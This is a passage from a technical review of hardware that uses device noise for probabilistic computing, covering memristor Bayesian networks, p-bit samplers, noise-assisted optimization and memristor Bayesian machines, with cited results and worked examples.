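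To test the model term, researchers mix familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher model term than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. A separate test, calibration, checks whether confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on about 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence.

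### Why ordinary device noise is not enough

A neural network on any noisy chip gives predictions that vary from run to run. This variation reflects uncertainty about the weights only if the noise is largest on the weights that the training data constrain least.

For example, a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might start with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. It is then trained on 100 measurements, all made at x = (1, 0), each with a random error of standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule reduces the standard deviation of w₁ to 1/√101, or about 0.1. The standard deviation of w₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was always zero, so the measurements contain no information about w₂. The model's predictions therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the familiar input (1, 0) and 1 at the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

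If the same model runs on a chip whose devices all have a noise of 0.3, the spread is 0.3 at both inputs. This overstates the uncertainty about the familiar input and understates it for the unfamiliar one, and the spread can't be used to tell the two apart. To do better, the chip would need to set the spread of each weight without changing its mean.

The data can also make weights correlated. If all 100 measurements were at (1, 1), they would fix the sum w₁ + w₂ to within about 0.1 but would not narrow the difference, which would keep its original spread of 1.41. Variational inference, the method behind most of the hardware described here, usually ignores such correlations because it treats the weights as independent when it fits their means and spreads to the true distribution. In this example, it would give each weight a spread of 0.1 and the difference a spread of only 0.14. A software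 Bayesian network can therefore be overconfident, and a chip that copied it perfectly would be too.

### Storing the draws as programming errors

A chip can hold several separately programmed copies of a network. The programming errors differ between copies, so each copy is a different draw of the weights. The errors then stay fixed, so the chip uses the same draws for every input. This is valid because Bayesian averaging requires a variety of plausible weights but not new draws for each input.

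*Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that draws its weights from hafnium oxide filament devices. The network has 32 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and nine outputs, one for a healthy heartbeat and eight for types of arrhythmia.

The spread of a filament device falls as its conductance rises, so choosing the mean also fixes the spread. Using a pair of devices for each weight gives more freedom, because the weight's mean and variance are then

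$$\mu = G_+ - G_- , \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma^2(G_+) + \sigma^2(G_-) .$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a device's conductance has a spread of 8 microsiemens at 40, 6 at 60 and 4 at 80. A weight of 20, the difference between two devices' conductances, can then be 60 − 40, with a spread of 10, or 80 − 60, with a spread of 7.2. The largest weights offer no choice of spread because they need one device at the top of its range and the other at the bottom.

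Ordinary variational training often asks for combinations of mean and spread that no pair of devices can produce. Bonnet and colleagues therefore added a "technological loss" to the training:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,p\big) - \log U(\mu, \sigma) .$$

The first term, standard in variational inference, measures how far the chosen distribution q is from the true one p. The function U is close to 1 near combinations that the researchers measured on real devices and close to 0 elsewhere. With their settings, the penalty is negligible at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest measured combination, about 0.9 at 0.3 and about 8.8 at 0.5. Training took more than five times as long with the penalty, but according to Bonnet and colleagues, the network would have performed poorly on the devices without it.

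They programmed 50 copies of the network using 15 physical arrays of 1,024 devices. They programmed each array five times, which the paper describes as 75 arrays. The arrays carried out the multiplications for 1,000 test heartbeats, and software applied the functions between layers. The test included one type of arrhythmia absent from training.

| Network | Accuracy | Flagging its own errors (AUC) | Detecting the unseen arrhythmia (AUC) |
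|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, software | 80% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, software | 79% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian, simulated filament devices | 76% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian, real filament devices | 75% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The first three rows are averages over ten training runs. The last row is for a single network, so its 0.99 does not show that hardware outperforms software, whose best run scored 1. The devices appear to have lowered accuracy by about four points, with no visible effect on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Fewer copies would have been enough for most purposes, since ten already gave an AUC of 0.96 for the unseen arrhythmia.

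The test was narrow because the unseen inputs all belonged to one type of arrhythmia. The table also omits deep ensembles, a common software method that estimates uncertainty using a set of ordinary networks trained separately. Bonnet and colleagues argue that an ensemble would need more precise weights than these devices can hold.

Their phase-change version is a simulation based on measurements of 16,384 devices. In that material the spread grows with conductance, so a large weight cannot have a small spread. Average accuracy was 73 percent, and the AUC for the unseen arrhythmia was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the software network.

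### Using programming errors to find the distribution

Bonnet and colleagues trained their network in software and then copied it to the devices. Researchers from the same French laboratories had earlier used device randomness in the training itself. Dalgaty, Castellani and colleagues (2020), in *In-situ learning harnessing intrinsic resistive memory variability through Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, implemented a sampling method that wanders through the space of possible weights and spends most of its time where the weights are most plausible:

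1. Program one row of the array with a set of weights g.
2. Program the next row, aiming for the same conductances. The programming errors produce a slightly different set, g′.
3. Calculate how well each set explains the training data D, and accept g′ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p(D \mid g')\,p(g')}{p(D \mid g)\,p(g)}\right) .$$

4. If g′ is accepted, continue from its row. Otherwise add one to a counter for the old row and program the new row again.

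If a new set of weights is half as plausible as the current one, the method accepts it half the time, so the search can move away from the best answer after finding it. To make a prediction, the system averages the answers of all rows, giving more influence to rows with high counters.

This method preserves the correlations between weights, which is hard to do when copying weights from software to devices. In the example where the data determine only the sum of two weights, to within 0.1, an independent error of 0.3 on each device would widen the spread of the sum to about 0.44. Step 3 avoids this because it evaluates the conductances that the devices actually took.

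Dalgaty and colleagues ran the method on a chip with 16,384 hafnium-oxide devices. To classify breast tissue as malignant or benign, they used 256 rows of 16 weights and discarded the first 32 rows, which still depended on the starting point. Median accuracy over 100 training runs was 96.3 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for a small software network with the same number of weights. C2N, a French nanoscience centre that took part in the work, reports that the team also used the method to detect heart arrhythmia.

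The breast-tissue model is a logistic regression, equivalent to a single layer with one output. A computer read the conductances, did the multiplications and decided which rows to accept, so the array supplied only the random numbers and the memory. Dalgaty and colleagues compared accuracy but did not evaluate the uncertainty estimates against those of a software sampler.

They also simulated a task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. The median score was 475 out of 500, compared with 420 for a conventional learning method of similar size. Permanent differences between devices barely affected the score. In a method that relies on random jumps, such differences can simply change the jumps slightly.

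### Why the sampling method did not scale

Dalgaty, Yamada and colleagues explained in *Scaling-up Memristor Monte Carlo with magnetic domain-wall physics* (2023) why nobody had made Memristor Monte Carlo work for large networks. Random jumps find plausible weights too slowly when there are millions of weights, and every jump requires a pass through all the training data. The jumps are also too big, because at conductances of tens of microsiemens, the range within three standard deviations covers more than a fifth of the device's full range.

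The link between mean and spread also means that a device makes smaller jumps at higher conductance and so tends to stay there. The sampler therefore drifts toward the region where all the conductances are high. The acceptance rule can in principle correct for the unequal jumps, but only if the designer has an accurate model of them, and even then the sampler would leave this region slowly.

Dalgaty and colleagues proposed a different algorithm and a different device, a magnetic strip in which the magnetization points up on one side of a boundary, called a domain wall, and down on the other. The wall's position sets the conductance, and current pulses push the wall in either direction. In their simulations, the random part of each movement does not depend on the wall's position, except at the ends of the strip.

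The algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, combines a small step down the slope of the loss with a random kick:

$$\Delta g = -\tau\,\nabla L(g) + \sqrt{2\tau}\,\epsilon .$$

Here L is the negative logarithm of the plausibility of the weights g, ε is a standard normal random number, and τ is the step size. With τ = 0.0001, the formula multiplies the slope by 0.0001, but the random kick has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the kicks usually dominate each step. Each step needs only a small batch of training data.

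A forward pulse followed by an equal backward pulse returns the wall to its starting place on average. The random parts of the two movements do not cancel. If each has a standard deviation of s, their sum has a standard deviation of √2 s, and this noise provides the kick. Making one pulse slightly longer adds the step down the slope. The extra length also adds noise, so the controller shortens the equal part of the pair to keep the total noise at the intended level.

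Dalgaty and colleagues simulated this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 64 stored draws. Accuracy was 86.3 percent with exact arithmetic, 85.7 percent when the shortest possible pulse limited updates to 7-bit precision, 81.6 percent at 6 bits and 51.6 percent at 4 bits. Their older method never did better than guessing on this network. They report only accuracy, not whether the draws could be used to detect unfamiliar images.

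Storing draws also takes a lot of memory. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so 64 copies with two devices per weight would need about 1.5 billion devices. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026) proposes running many Langevin samplers in parallel on noisy analog memory as the next step, but it reports no results.

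### Separating the mean from the noise

A chip can avoid storing copies of the weights by drawing new ones for every pass, for example by reprogramming its devices each time. Sebastian, Pendurthi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-dimensional materials-based probabilistic synapses and reconfigurable neurons for measuring inference uncertainty*, used memory transistors with a channel one molecular layer thick. Each time they erased and reprogrammed a transistor, its conductance took a new value from a normal distribution. Changing the programming voltage shifted the mean and spread of that distribution.

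Sebastian and colleagues separated the mean from the spread by using pairs of transistors, reprogramming one for every draw and leaving the other alone. Over 300 draws, the first transistor's conductance averaged 5 nanosiemens with a spread of 0.49, while the second's stayed close to 8.89. The difference between them had a mean of −3.9 and the same spread as the first. Changing the steady transistor therefore moves the mean without altering the spread. They measured this on real devices but simulated the complete network.

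In *Bayesian Inference on Binary Spiking Networks Leveraging Nanoscale Device Stochasticity* (2023), Katti, Skatchkovsky and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole arrays of phase-change memory. One array holds the weights and a smaller one supplies the noise. They first considered using a single pair of devices for both, but found no settings that gave the right mean and variance across a useful range of weights.

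Their weights can only be +1 or −1, which makes the problem easier. The probability of +1 determines both the mean and the variance of such a weight, so there is no separate spread to set. The chip stores a number r for each weight, adds noise δ and keeps the sign of the result:

$$w = \operatorname{sign}(r + \delta) .$$

Every weight can use noise of the same strength. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.8, r = 0.5 gives +1 about 73 percent of the time and r = 1 about 89 percent, compared with exact Bayesian values of 73 and 88 percent. To limit the noise added by errors in the stored numbers, the chip reads the noise array with pulses eight times as long, which gives that array eight times the influence.

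Most of this noise is programming error, so the array gives a new draw only when the chip rewrites the array or picks a different column of noise values. With only one column, all the weights in a row share the same noise value, and this correlation made calibration much worse. With 16 columns to choose from, the network matched an 8-bit software version in accuracy and calibration on a breast-cancer dataset.

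Katti and colleagues obtained these results on an emulator that reproduces the noise of more than 10,000 measured devices. As a control, they averaged a set of ordinary networks with identical target weights but different device errors. This gave worse results than the Bayesian design, which supports the argument that noise has to follow a learned distribution to be informative.

### One device with two controls

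A domain wall can supply fresh noise if it stays in one place and fluctuates with heat. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) built such a device, described in *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics*. Current pulses set the mean of the sensor readings by moving the wall to a chosen position under the sensor. A voltage across the sensor changes how firmly the magnetization holds its direction, and so how much the wall fluctuates.

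Five thousand readings at each of three wall positions formed normal distributions with different means and the same spread. With the wall in the middle, raising the voltage from −0.3 to 0.3 volts increased the spread. These are direct measurements of the two controls a Bayesian weight needs, one for the mean and one for the spread. They do not cover every combination of position and voltage, and the spread probably shrinks near the ends of the range because the sensor's response levels off once the wall is no longer beneath it. The test for a normal distribution ignores the order of the readings, so it cannot show whether successive readings are independent.

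Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in software and replaced each weight's mean and spread with the nearest values the device could produce. They did not build an array of devices to run the network. They report 78.5 percent accuracy and confidence that closely matched accuracy. They give no separate result for the software network before the replacement, so the effect of using the device's values is unclear. They also did not test unfamiliar images.

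### Noise on a layer's output

In the chaotic-light photonic system that Klein describes, the number of arriving photons follows Bose-Einstein statistics. That distribution is lopsided, with many low counts and a long tail of high ones, whereas most Bayesian networks assume a symmetrical normal distribution. A detector that averages over many independent fluctuations measures a distribution much closer to normal, with a smaller relative spread. Averaging 25 fluctuations, for example, reduces the relative spread to a fifth.

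Borras, Wang and colleagues (2026) review earlier machines in *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks* and point out that most photonic designs apply the noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. The mean is then the result of the layer's calculation and depends on the input. One design based on quantum vacuum noise has no adjustable spread. Its outputs jump between two values, and Borras and colleagues regard it as a form of dropout.

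They then used simulations to find which hardware limits a Bayesian network can tolerate. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, and tightened one limit at a time until the AUC fell by 5 percent. The table gives results for additive noise.

| Hardware limit | Noise on the weights | Noise on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of inputs | at least 4 bits | at least 4 bits |
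| Largest mean the hardware can represent | above 0.05 | above 2,100 |
| Largest spread the hardware can produce | above 0.03 | above 0.11 |
| Smallest spread the hardware can produce | below 2.0 | below 0.9 |
| Random error in setting the mean | below 2.1 | below 80 |

These figures apply to this network and assume that the other limits are absent. The network detected unfamiliar images more reliably with noise on the weights. With noise on the outputs, it tolerated much larger errors in the mean but required hardware with an enormous range. Borras and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the network having 11.7 million random weights but only 0.6 million random outputs. In both cases, the hardware had to represent negative means. Accuracy fell by at least 30 percent when the weights were restricted to positive means, and the network failed completely when the outputs were.

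Noise can also multiply the signal, as it does in some photonic systems:

$$\text{additive: } \mu + \sigma\epsilon , \qquad \text{multiplicative: } \mu(1 + \sigma\epsilon) .$$

Multiplicative noise vanishes when the mean is zero, so it cannot represent a weight that is probably small but not determined by the data, like w₂ in the two-weight example.

Borras and colleagues tested the combined effect of several hardware limits by simulating a photonic machine with values taken from a real one. The real machine can represent means from −1 to 1, and the relative spread of its multiplicative noise can vary only between 0.234 and 0.468. A network trained without these limits did badly on the simulated machine. Including the limits in training restored most of the lost performance when the noise was applied to the weights. But the real machine applies noise to the outputs, and in that mode training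 failed until they simulated a wider range of means. Their results suggest that the existing machine would have to change before it could run a network of this size.

The simulations assume normal, independent noise. Correlated light fluctuations would make several draws behave like fewer, and the study does not measure that effect.

### Random thresholds

Noise can also enter at the neurons. In a spiking network, a neuron fires, or sends a pulse, when its input exceeds a threshold. In *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian*, Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026) made the threshold random with a magnetic tunnel junction, which is two magnetic layers separated by a thin barrier. A voltage pulse flips the magnetization of one layer with a probability that rises smoothly with the voltage. If the threshold has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, an input of 1.1 makes the neuron fire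 69 percent of the time.

Randomizing the neurons' thresholds instead of the weights takes far fewer random devices. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 neurons and ten outputs has 477,600 weights but only 810 neurons that need a threshold.

In software, this network reached 99.07 percent accuracy on handwritten digits. Its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p where p is the probability given to the correct label, was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the best of the other Bayesian methods tested. Those values correspond to typical probabilities of about 96.9 and 96.0 percent for the correct digit. The improvement does not come from calibration alone, because a more accurate network also scores better on this measure.

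Zheng and colleagues argue that random thresholds are equivalent to random weights in a wide network. The noise from many weights adds up to a nearly normal disturbance at each neuron, and a random threshold can produce the same disturbance. This works as long as the total noise is about the same for every input. That condition may fail for unfamiliar inputs, which matter most for epistemic uncertainty. In the two-weight example, the learned weight noise is ten times as large at (0, 1) as at (1, 0), while a random threshold would add the same amount at both.

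Borras and colleagues' finding that noise on the outputs is less effective for detecting unfamiliar images supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues tested their network on rotated digits, where it had a lower negative log-likelihood than another Bayesian method. Because a rotated digit still has a correct label, this tests whether the network's confidence is sensible on distorted inputs, not whether it can detect unfamiliar ones.

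Zheng and colleagues also ran a smaller network, with 20 hidden neurons, on real magnetic junctions and tested it on 100 images, ten of each digit. The junctions determined which neurons fired, and a computer calculated the weighted sums between the layers. Overall accuracy was the same as in software, but the negative log-likelihood was slightly higher for some digits. The measured spread of some neurons' firing rates differed from the prediction, which they attributed to imperfect calibration of each neuron's noise.

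## Networks of noisy devices that sample and search

In the Bayesian networks above, signals pass in one direction, from the input to the answer. Random devices can also be connected in both directions, so that each one's output changes the probabilities of the others. The network then draws samples from a distribution set by its connections, and can be used to search for solutions to hard puzzles or generate images.

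### Sampling with p-bits

A p-bit fluctuates between two values, here −1 and +1. Its input I sets the probability of +1:

$$P(m = +1) = \frac{1 + \tanh(I)}{2} .$$

The probability is 50 percent at I = 0, 88 percent at I = 1 and 12 percent at I = −1. *p-Bits for Probabilistic Spin Logic* (2018) writes this rule as m = sgn(tanh(I) + r), where r is a random number between −1 and 1, redrawn for each update.

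In a network, the other p-bits set the input:

$$I_i = \sum_j J_{ij} m_j + h_i .$$

The coupling J_ij is the same in both directions. If it is positive, p-bits i and j tend to take the same value. The bias h_i favours one value regardless of the neighbours. These numbers also define an energy for every state of the network and a probability that falls as the energy rises, known as the Boltzmann distribution:

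$$E(m) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} m_i m_j - \sum_i h_i m_i , \qquad P(m) \propto e^{-E(m)} .$$

Updating one p-bit at a time samples this distribution. If every p-bit except number i stays still, the only part of the energy that can change is −I_i m_i. The two options for m_i therefore have weights of e^I and e^(−I), and the probability of +1 is

$$\frac{e^{I_i}}{e^{I_i} + e^{-I_i}} = \frac{1 + \tanh(I_i)}{2} ,$$

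which is the p-bit rule. Each update thus redraws one value with exactly the probability that the Boltzmann distribution gives it, so a network that already follows the distribution continues to do so. Because updates can eventually turn any state into any other, the network also approaches the distribution from any starting point. Statisticians call this method Gibbs sampling.

Take two p-bits with J = 1 and no bias. The energy is −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree. There are two states of each kind, so the probability of agreement is

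$$\frac{2e}{2e + 2e^{-1}} = 0.88 .$$

Only p-bits that are not directly coupled can safely update at the same moment. If the two coupled p-bits do so, each takes the other's old value with a probability of 88 percent, so a pair with different values usually just swaps them. In the long run the two match only 50 percent of the time, as if they had no connection.

### Devices that fluctuate

A magnetic tunnel junction has a different resistance depending on whether its two layers point the same way or in opposite directions. If the junction has a low energy barrier, heat flips one layer at random, so the resistance gives a random bit. In *Experimental Demonstration of Probabilistic Spin Logic by Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, Lv, Bloom and Wang (2019) controlled the odds with a current, which exerts a torque on the magnetization. More current makes the layers more likely to switch to opposite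 directions.

Volatile memristors are resistive devices that lose their state when the voltage is removed. In *Integration of Reconfigurable p‐Bit and 1R Crossbar Array for Memristive Probabilistic Computing*, Soh, Kim and colleagues (2026) built p-bits from volatile memristors in which a voltage pulse drives silver ions through porous silicon dioxide until they form a conducting filament. The filament takes a random amount of time to form. The circuit outputs a 1 if it forms before the fixed-length pulse ends and a 0 otherwise. The filament then breaks up on its own.

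| Pulse height | Average time to form | Standard deviation | Chance of a 1 with a 50-microsecond pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 V | 71.7 µs | 12.1 µs | 4% |
| 2.0 V | 50.4 µs | 8.9 µs | 48% |
| 2.5 V | 37.8 µs | 8.5 µs | 92% |

The last column follows from the other figures if the times are normally distributed. It agrees with a direct test of five devices, in which the pulse height that gave even odds averaged 2.00 volts and varied by less than 0.02 volts.

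In *Probabilistic computing with NbOx metal-insulator transition-based self-oscillatory pbit*, Rhee, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a niobium-oxide device that needs no pulses. A constant voltage heats the device to just above the temperature at which the oxide becomes metallic, about 1,070 kelvin in their model. Small electrical and thermal noise can push it back below that temperature. It then turns insulating, cools, switches on again and produces a spike of current, which counts as a 1. The measured probability of a spike fell from 1 at 1.32 volts to 0.71 at 1.38 volts and 0.003 at 1.44 volts. The device produced a bit every 260 nanoseconds.

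Rhee and colleagues then simulated a network of these devices to find the smallest set of points that touches every line in a graph. The graph had six points and seven lines, and the two correct answers came up most often in 2,000 iterations. There are only 64 possible sets, so checking each one would have been quicker. The simulation shows that the device's response curve suits the method, but not that the method is useful on hard problems.

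The input to a p-bit changes constantly as its neighbours fluctuate. When the input returns to an earlier value, the probability should return too. In *Superior probabilistic computing using operationally stable probabilistic-bit constructed by a manganite nanowire*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this by repeatedly switching a nanowire between nine currents. The standard error of its probabilities was at most 1.3 percent, compared with the 11 to 16 percent they describe as typical of several other kinds of device. In their simulations of a family tree, less stable p-bits gave larger errors in the estimated genetic correlation between relatives. However, they measured the nanowire's response at 97 kelvin (−176 °C). It also takes 3 to 4 milliseconds to switch, more than ten thousand times as long as the niobium-oxide device takes to produce a bit.

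### A logic gate that runs backwards

Soh and colleagues connected their silver p-bits to a crossbar that stores the couplings and adds up each p-bit's next input. They demonstrated the system on an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Their p-bits take the values 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. For inputs a and b and output c, one suitable energy is

$$E = ab - 2(a+b)c + 3c .$$

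The four correct rows of the AND table have an energy of 0. The four incorrect ones have an energy of 1 or 3, so they come up less often. Fixing a and b makes the correct output the most likely. Fixing c at 1 makes a = b = 1 the most likely input, so the gate also finds the inputs that would produce a given output.

The physical system did both. When all three p-bits were free, each correct row of the truth table appeared in more than 20 percent of 100 iterations. Reprogramming the crossbar turned the AND gate into a NAND gate, whose output is the opposite. The amplifiers were on a breadboard, and a microcontroller read each sum and generated the next pulse.

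The larger demonstration, a simulation, combined 12 p-bits into a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers. When given 2 × 2, the circuit output 4 most often. It also worked backwards from a product to its factors, finding 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 for 2, and all seven possible pairs for 0. The measurements cover only three p-bits, too few to show whether differences between devices and slow mixing between states would spoil a larger network.

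### Escaping poor solutions

Many optimization problems amount to finding the state with the lowest energy. A Hopfield network, a simpler relative of a p-bit network, updates each node v_i by a fixed threshold rule. Cai, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing Intrinsic Noise in Memristor Hopfield Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, add a noise term η_i:

$$v_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \sum_j W_{ij} v_j + \eta_i \ge \theta_i , \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

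Here W_ij is the weight of a connection and θ_i is the threshold. Without noise, updating one node at a time never raises the energy, so the network can settle in a state that no single change improves, even if a much better state exists.

Cai and colleagues used Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A cube, for example, can be treated as a graph with eight nodes and twelve edges, with black and white marking the two groups. If the corners of the top face alternate in colour and each bottom corner matches the one above it, the eight horizontal edges join different colours, but the four vertical ones do not. Changing the colour of any one corner lowers the count from eight to seven, so the noise-free network stays where it is.

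The best colouring scores twelve, and the network can reach it after noise changes a single corner. Suppose noise changes one top corner, which lowers the score from eight to seven. If the network next updates a neighbouring top corner, that corner changes too and the score returns to eight. Ordinary updates then raise it to nine and then twelve. If the network instead updates the first corner again, the original colouring returns, and noise must change another corner before the network can leave it.

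The same noise is less likely to disturb a good solution. With weights of −1 and thresholds of zero, the sum at each corner is 1 in size in the poor colouring and 3 in the best one. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 flips the sign of a sum of size 1 about 16 percent of the time, but that of a sum of size 3 only about 0.1 percent of the time. Reducing the noise during the search, a method called simulated annealing, lets the network change state often at first and then settle.

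In simulations of 60-node graphs, Cai and colleagues found that a noise level of about 1.5 worked best. With no noise or much more than this, the network almost never found the optimum. Decreasing the noise over time worked better than keeping it constant. Keeping the noise constant but making the threshold stricter in later cycles worked nearly as well, which is useful because designers cannot always turn down the noise in a crossbar.

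They then solved a 60-node problem on a real crossbar in as few as ten cycles. But after the crossbar did the multiplication, a control computer added the noise they were testing. The experiment shows that noise helps and that a crossbar can do the arithmetic, but not that the crossbar's own noise is enough.

Much of the deviation in Cai and colleagues' hardware comes from wire resistance and programming errors, which slightly alter the problem instead of randomly perturbing the network. In simulation, arrays of up to 1,024 by 1,024 devices deviated less than the search needed. They therefore propose adding a row of memristors to inject telegraph noise.

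A search can also get stuck in a loop, a problem Langenegger and colleagues address in *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022). They represent each attribute of an object, such as its colour or shape, as a long list of +1s and −1s, and multiply these lists entry by entry to represent the whole object. The task is to recover the attributes from the product, and three attributes with 100 options each already allow a million combinations.

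The system keeps a guess for every attribute. To improve the guess for colour, it multiplies the product by its guesses for the other attributes, which cancels them if they are right. A crossbar compares the result with all the colours at once. Without noise, the guesses can repeat the same sequence forever. Read noise in phase-change memory breaks the loop because it changes with each read, whereas a fixed error would leave the system deterministic, so it could still loop. Langenegger and colleagues ran the method on two phase-change chips. They report that this noise, together with a rule that ignores weak matches, lets the system solve problems at least 100,000 times larger.

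### Generating images

A p-bit network can generate images if training gives low energy to states that look like real images. Such a network is called a Boltzmann machine. Real images fall into separate groups, such as shoes and shirts, with high-energy states between them. The network rarely crosses from one group to another, because the chance of climbing an energy barrier ΔE on each attempt is roughly e^(−ΔE). If each attempt takes 100 nanoseconds, crossing a barrier of 5 takes about 15 microseconds, and crossing a barrier of 20 takes about 49 seconds. Training the network to fit the images better tends to raise the barriers.

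Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, propose a way around this for the chip company Extropic. Like a diffusion model, their system turns random noise into an image in several steps, each with its own Boltzmann machine. In each step, one part of the energy describes what slightly cleaner images look like, and the other keeps the new image close to the previous, noisier one.

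For black-and-white images, a single coupling between the old and new versions of each pixel can do the second job. If the noising process that the system learns to reverse flips 12 percent of pixels per step, the coupling is 1, because two p-bits with J = 1 disagree 12 percent of the time. If each step flips only 1 percent, the coupling rises to 2.3. The stronger coupling keeps the new image closer to the old one, so the network has fewer barriers to cross, but it needs more steps in total. Jelinčič and colleagues used two to eight steps.

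The researchers built and measured the random-bit circuit, which uses only ordinary transistors. The probability of a 1 followed the required S-shaped curve as the input voltage changed, and the correlation between successive values faded over about 100 nanoseconds. They simulated the image generator on graphics processors, and its quality on black-and-white Fashion-MNIST pictures matched that of conventional generators. The large energy saving they report is an estimate based on circuit measurements and a physical model.

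Other proposals use the noise in generative models. In *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), the physical motion of a noisy system turns random starting states into images of digits, without a separate sampling algorithm. So far this has been done only in simulation. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes a diffusion model in which a graphics processor would run the neural network and a p-bit computer would draw the samples.

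### Chips reported in 2026

Jelinčič and colleagues avoided magnetic junctions because nobody had yet integrated them tightly with transistors in a commercial process. In June 2026, Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* announced the first magnetic p-bit built directly on a silicon chip by semiconductor processes. A commercial foundry made the transistors, and the university added the magnetic devices on top. Measurements of the p-bit confirmed that its output fluctuates and that an input voltage controls the average output, but they did not test a network solving a problem.

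Extropic has since made a chip called Z1, in which each p-bit has 16 adjustable couplings. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes models for the chip that resemble the transformers behind large language models. These models use the average of many p-bit outputs as an ordinary number, which approaches tanh(I), a function often used in neural networks. Randomness is unwanted here, and averaging 100 independent outputs for an input near zero still leaves an error of about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The company trained the models digitally, and its figures for running them on Z1 chips alongside digital processors are estimates.

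The largest of these machines is digital, so p-bit methods do not depend on noisy devices. Camsari (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, reports linking reprogrammable digital chips into a network that makes more than a trillion updates a second. P-bits at the edge of a chip may act on outdated values from the next one, a milder form of the timing problem in the two-p-bit example. When the chips exchanged values often enough relative to the update rate, the machine matched a single graphics processor. When they exchanged values less often, its solutions still improved over time, but more slowly.

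### Neurons with one photon or one electron

When a neuron's signal is as small as a single particle, its output is random even in a perfect device. Dou, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks*, simulated three such neurons. One is a light detector that clicks if at least one photon arrives. For an average of λ photons, the probability of a click is

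$$P(\text{click}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda} ,$$

or 63 percent when λ = 1. Earlier experiments had already demonstrated this neuron. Another is a quantum dot, a tiny region that holds at most one extra electron. Its probability of being occupied follows the same S-shaped curve as a p-bit. The third starts with exactly one photon and transfers it to a second location with an adjustable probability.

Training requires calculating how a small change in a neuron's input z would change its output. A random outcome of 0 or 1 gives no useful derivative, but the probability p of a 1 changes smoothly with z, and for the quantum dot its derivative is p(1 − p). The network can therefore use random outcomes in the forward pass and this derivative in the backward pass.

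When a physical device's outcomes can be observed but p cannot, Dou and colleagues run each neuron K times and replace p with the fraction of 1s. Seven 1s in ten runs give an estimated derivative of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With one run the fraction is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero and the hidden layer learns nothing. On average the estimate is (1 − 1/K) times the true derivative, or half the true value for two runs and 90 percent for ten.

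In simulations with 400 hidden neurons, this method recognized more than 97 percent of handwritten digits after a few runs per layer, close to the result with the exact probabilities. A cruder shortcut, which sets the hidden neurons' derivative to 1, levelled off at about 93 percent. Most of these tests calculated the final scores with a function that compares all the outputs and is hard to build in hardware. With a simple linear output instead, accuracy was also limited to about 93 percent until Dou and colleagues added a second hidden layer.

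### A Bayesian machine with digital random bits

Hardware that computes with probabilities need not get its randomness from its devices, even if some are noisy. In *A Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine*, Harabi, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2021) built a chip with 2,048 memristors that combines several observations by Bayes' rule. For each possible conclusion, the chip multiplies the probabilities of the observations, and it does not use a neural network.

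The chip represents a probability as a stream of bits, so 0.4 is a stream in which 40 percent of the bits are 1. An AND gate multiplies two streams by outputting 1 only when both input bits are 1. If one stream has 50 percent 1s and the other 40 percent, the output is 1 about 20 percent of the time, as long as the streams are independent. If the same random number generated both bits at each step, the output would be 1 40 percent of the time.

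The memristors only store the probabilities, and the design uses two of them per bit to suppress their noise. The random bits come from linear-feedback shift registers, simple digital circuits whose output repeats after 255 steps. With arbitrary starting values, correlations between the registers caused small errors in the measured results. Choosing the starting values well made the results match Bayes' rule for all inputs, without the need for a more random source.

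A later version, described in *The Logarithmic Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (Turck, Harabi and colleagues, 2024), removes the random bits. It stores the logarithms of the probabilities as whole numbers, so it can add instead of multiplying. The chip identified sleep stages from brain and muscle signals with 72 percent accuracy.

In simulations of larger systems, both designs reached 90 percent accuracy at recognizing gestures, but the random version needed 255 steps and the logarithmic one needed only one. The random version had more trouble with sleep staging because that task involves small probabilities. A probability of 0.001 produces at least one 1 in only about a quarter of 255-step runs. With 8-bit probabilities, the random version reached at most 65 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the logarithmic design. With 16-bit probabilities, the random version reached only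 70 percent after 10,000 steps.

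## Whether device noise is cheaper and good enough

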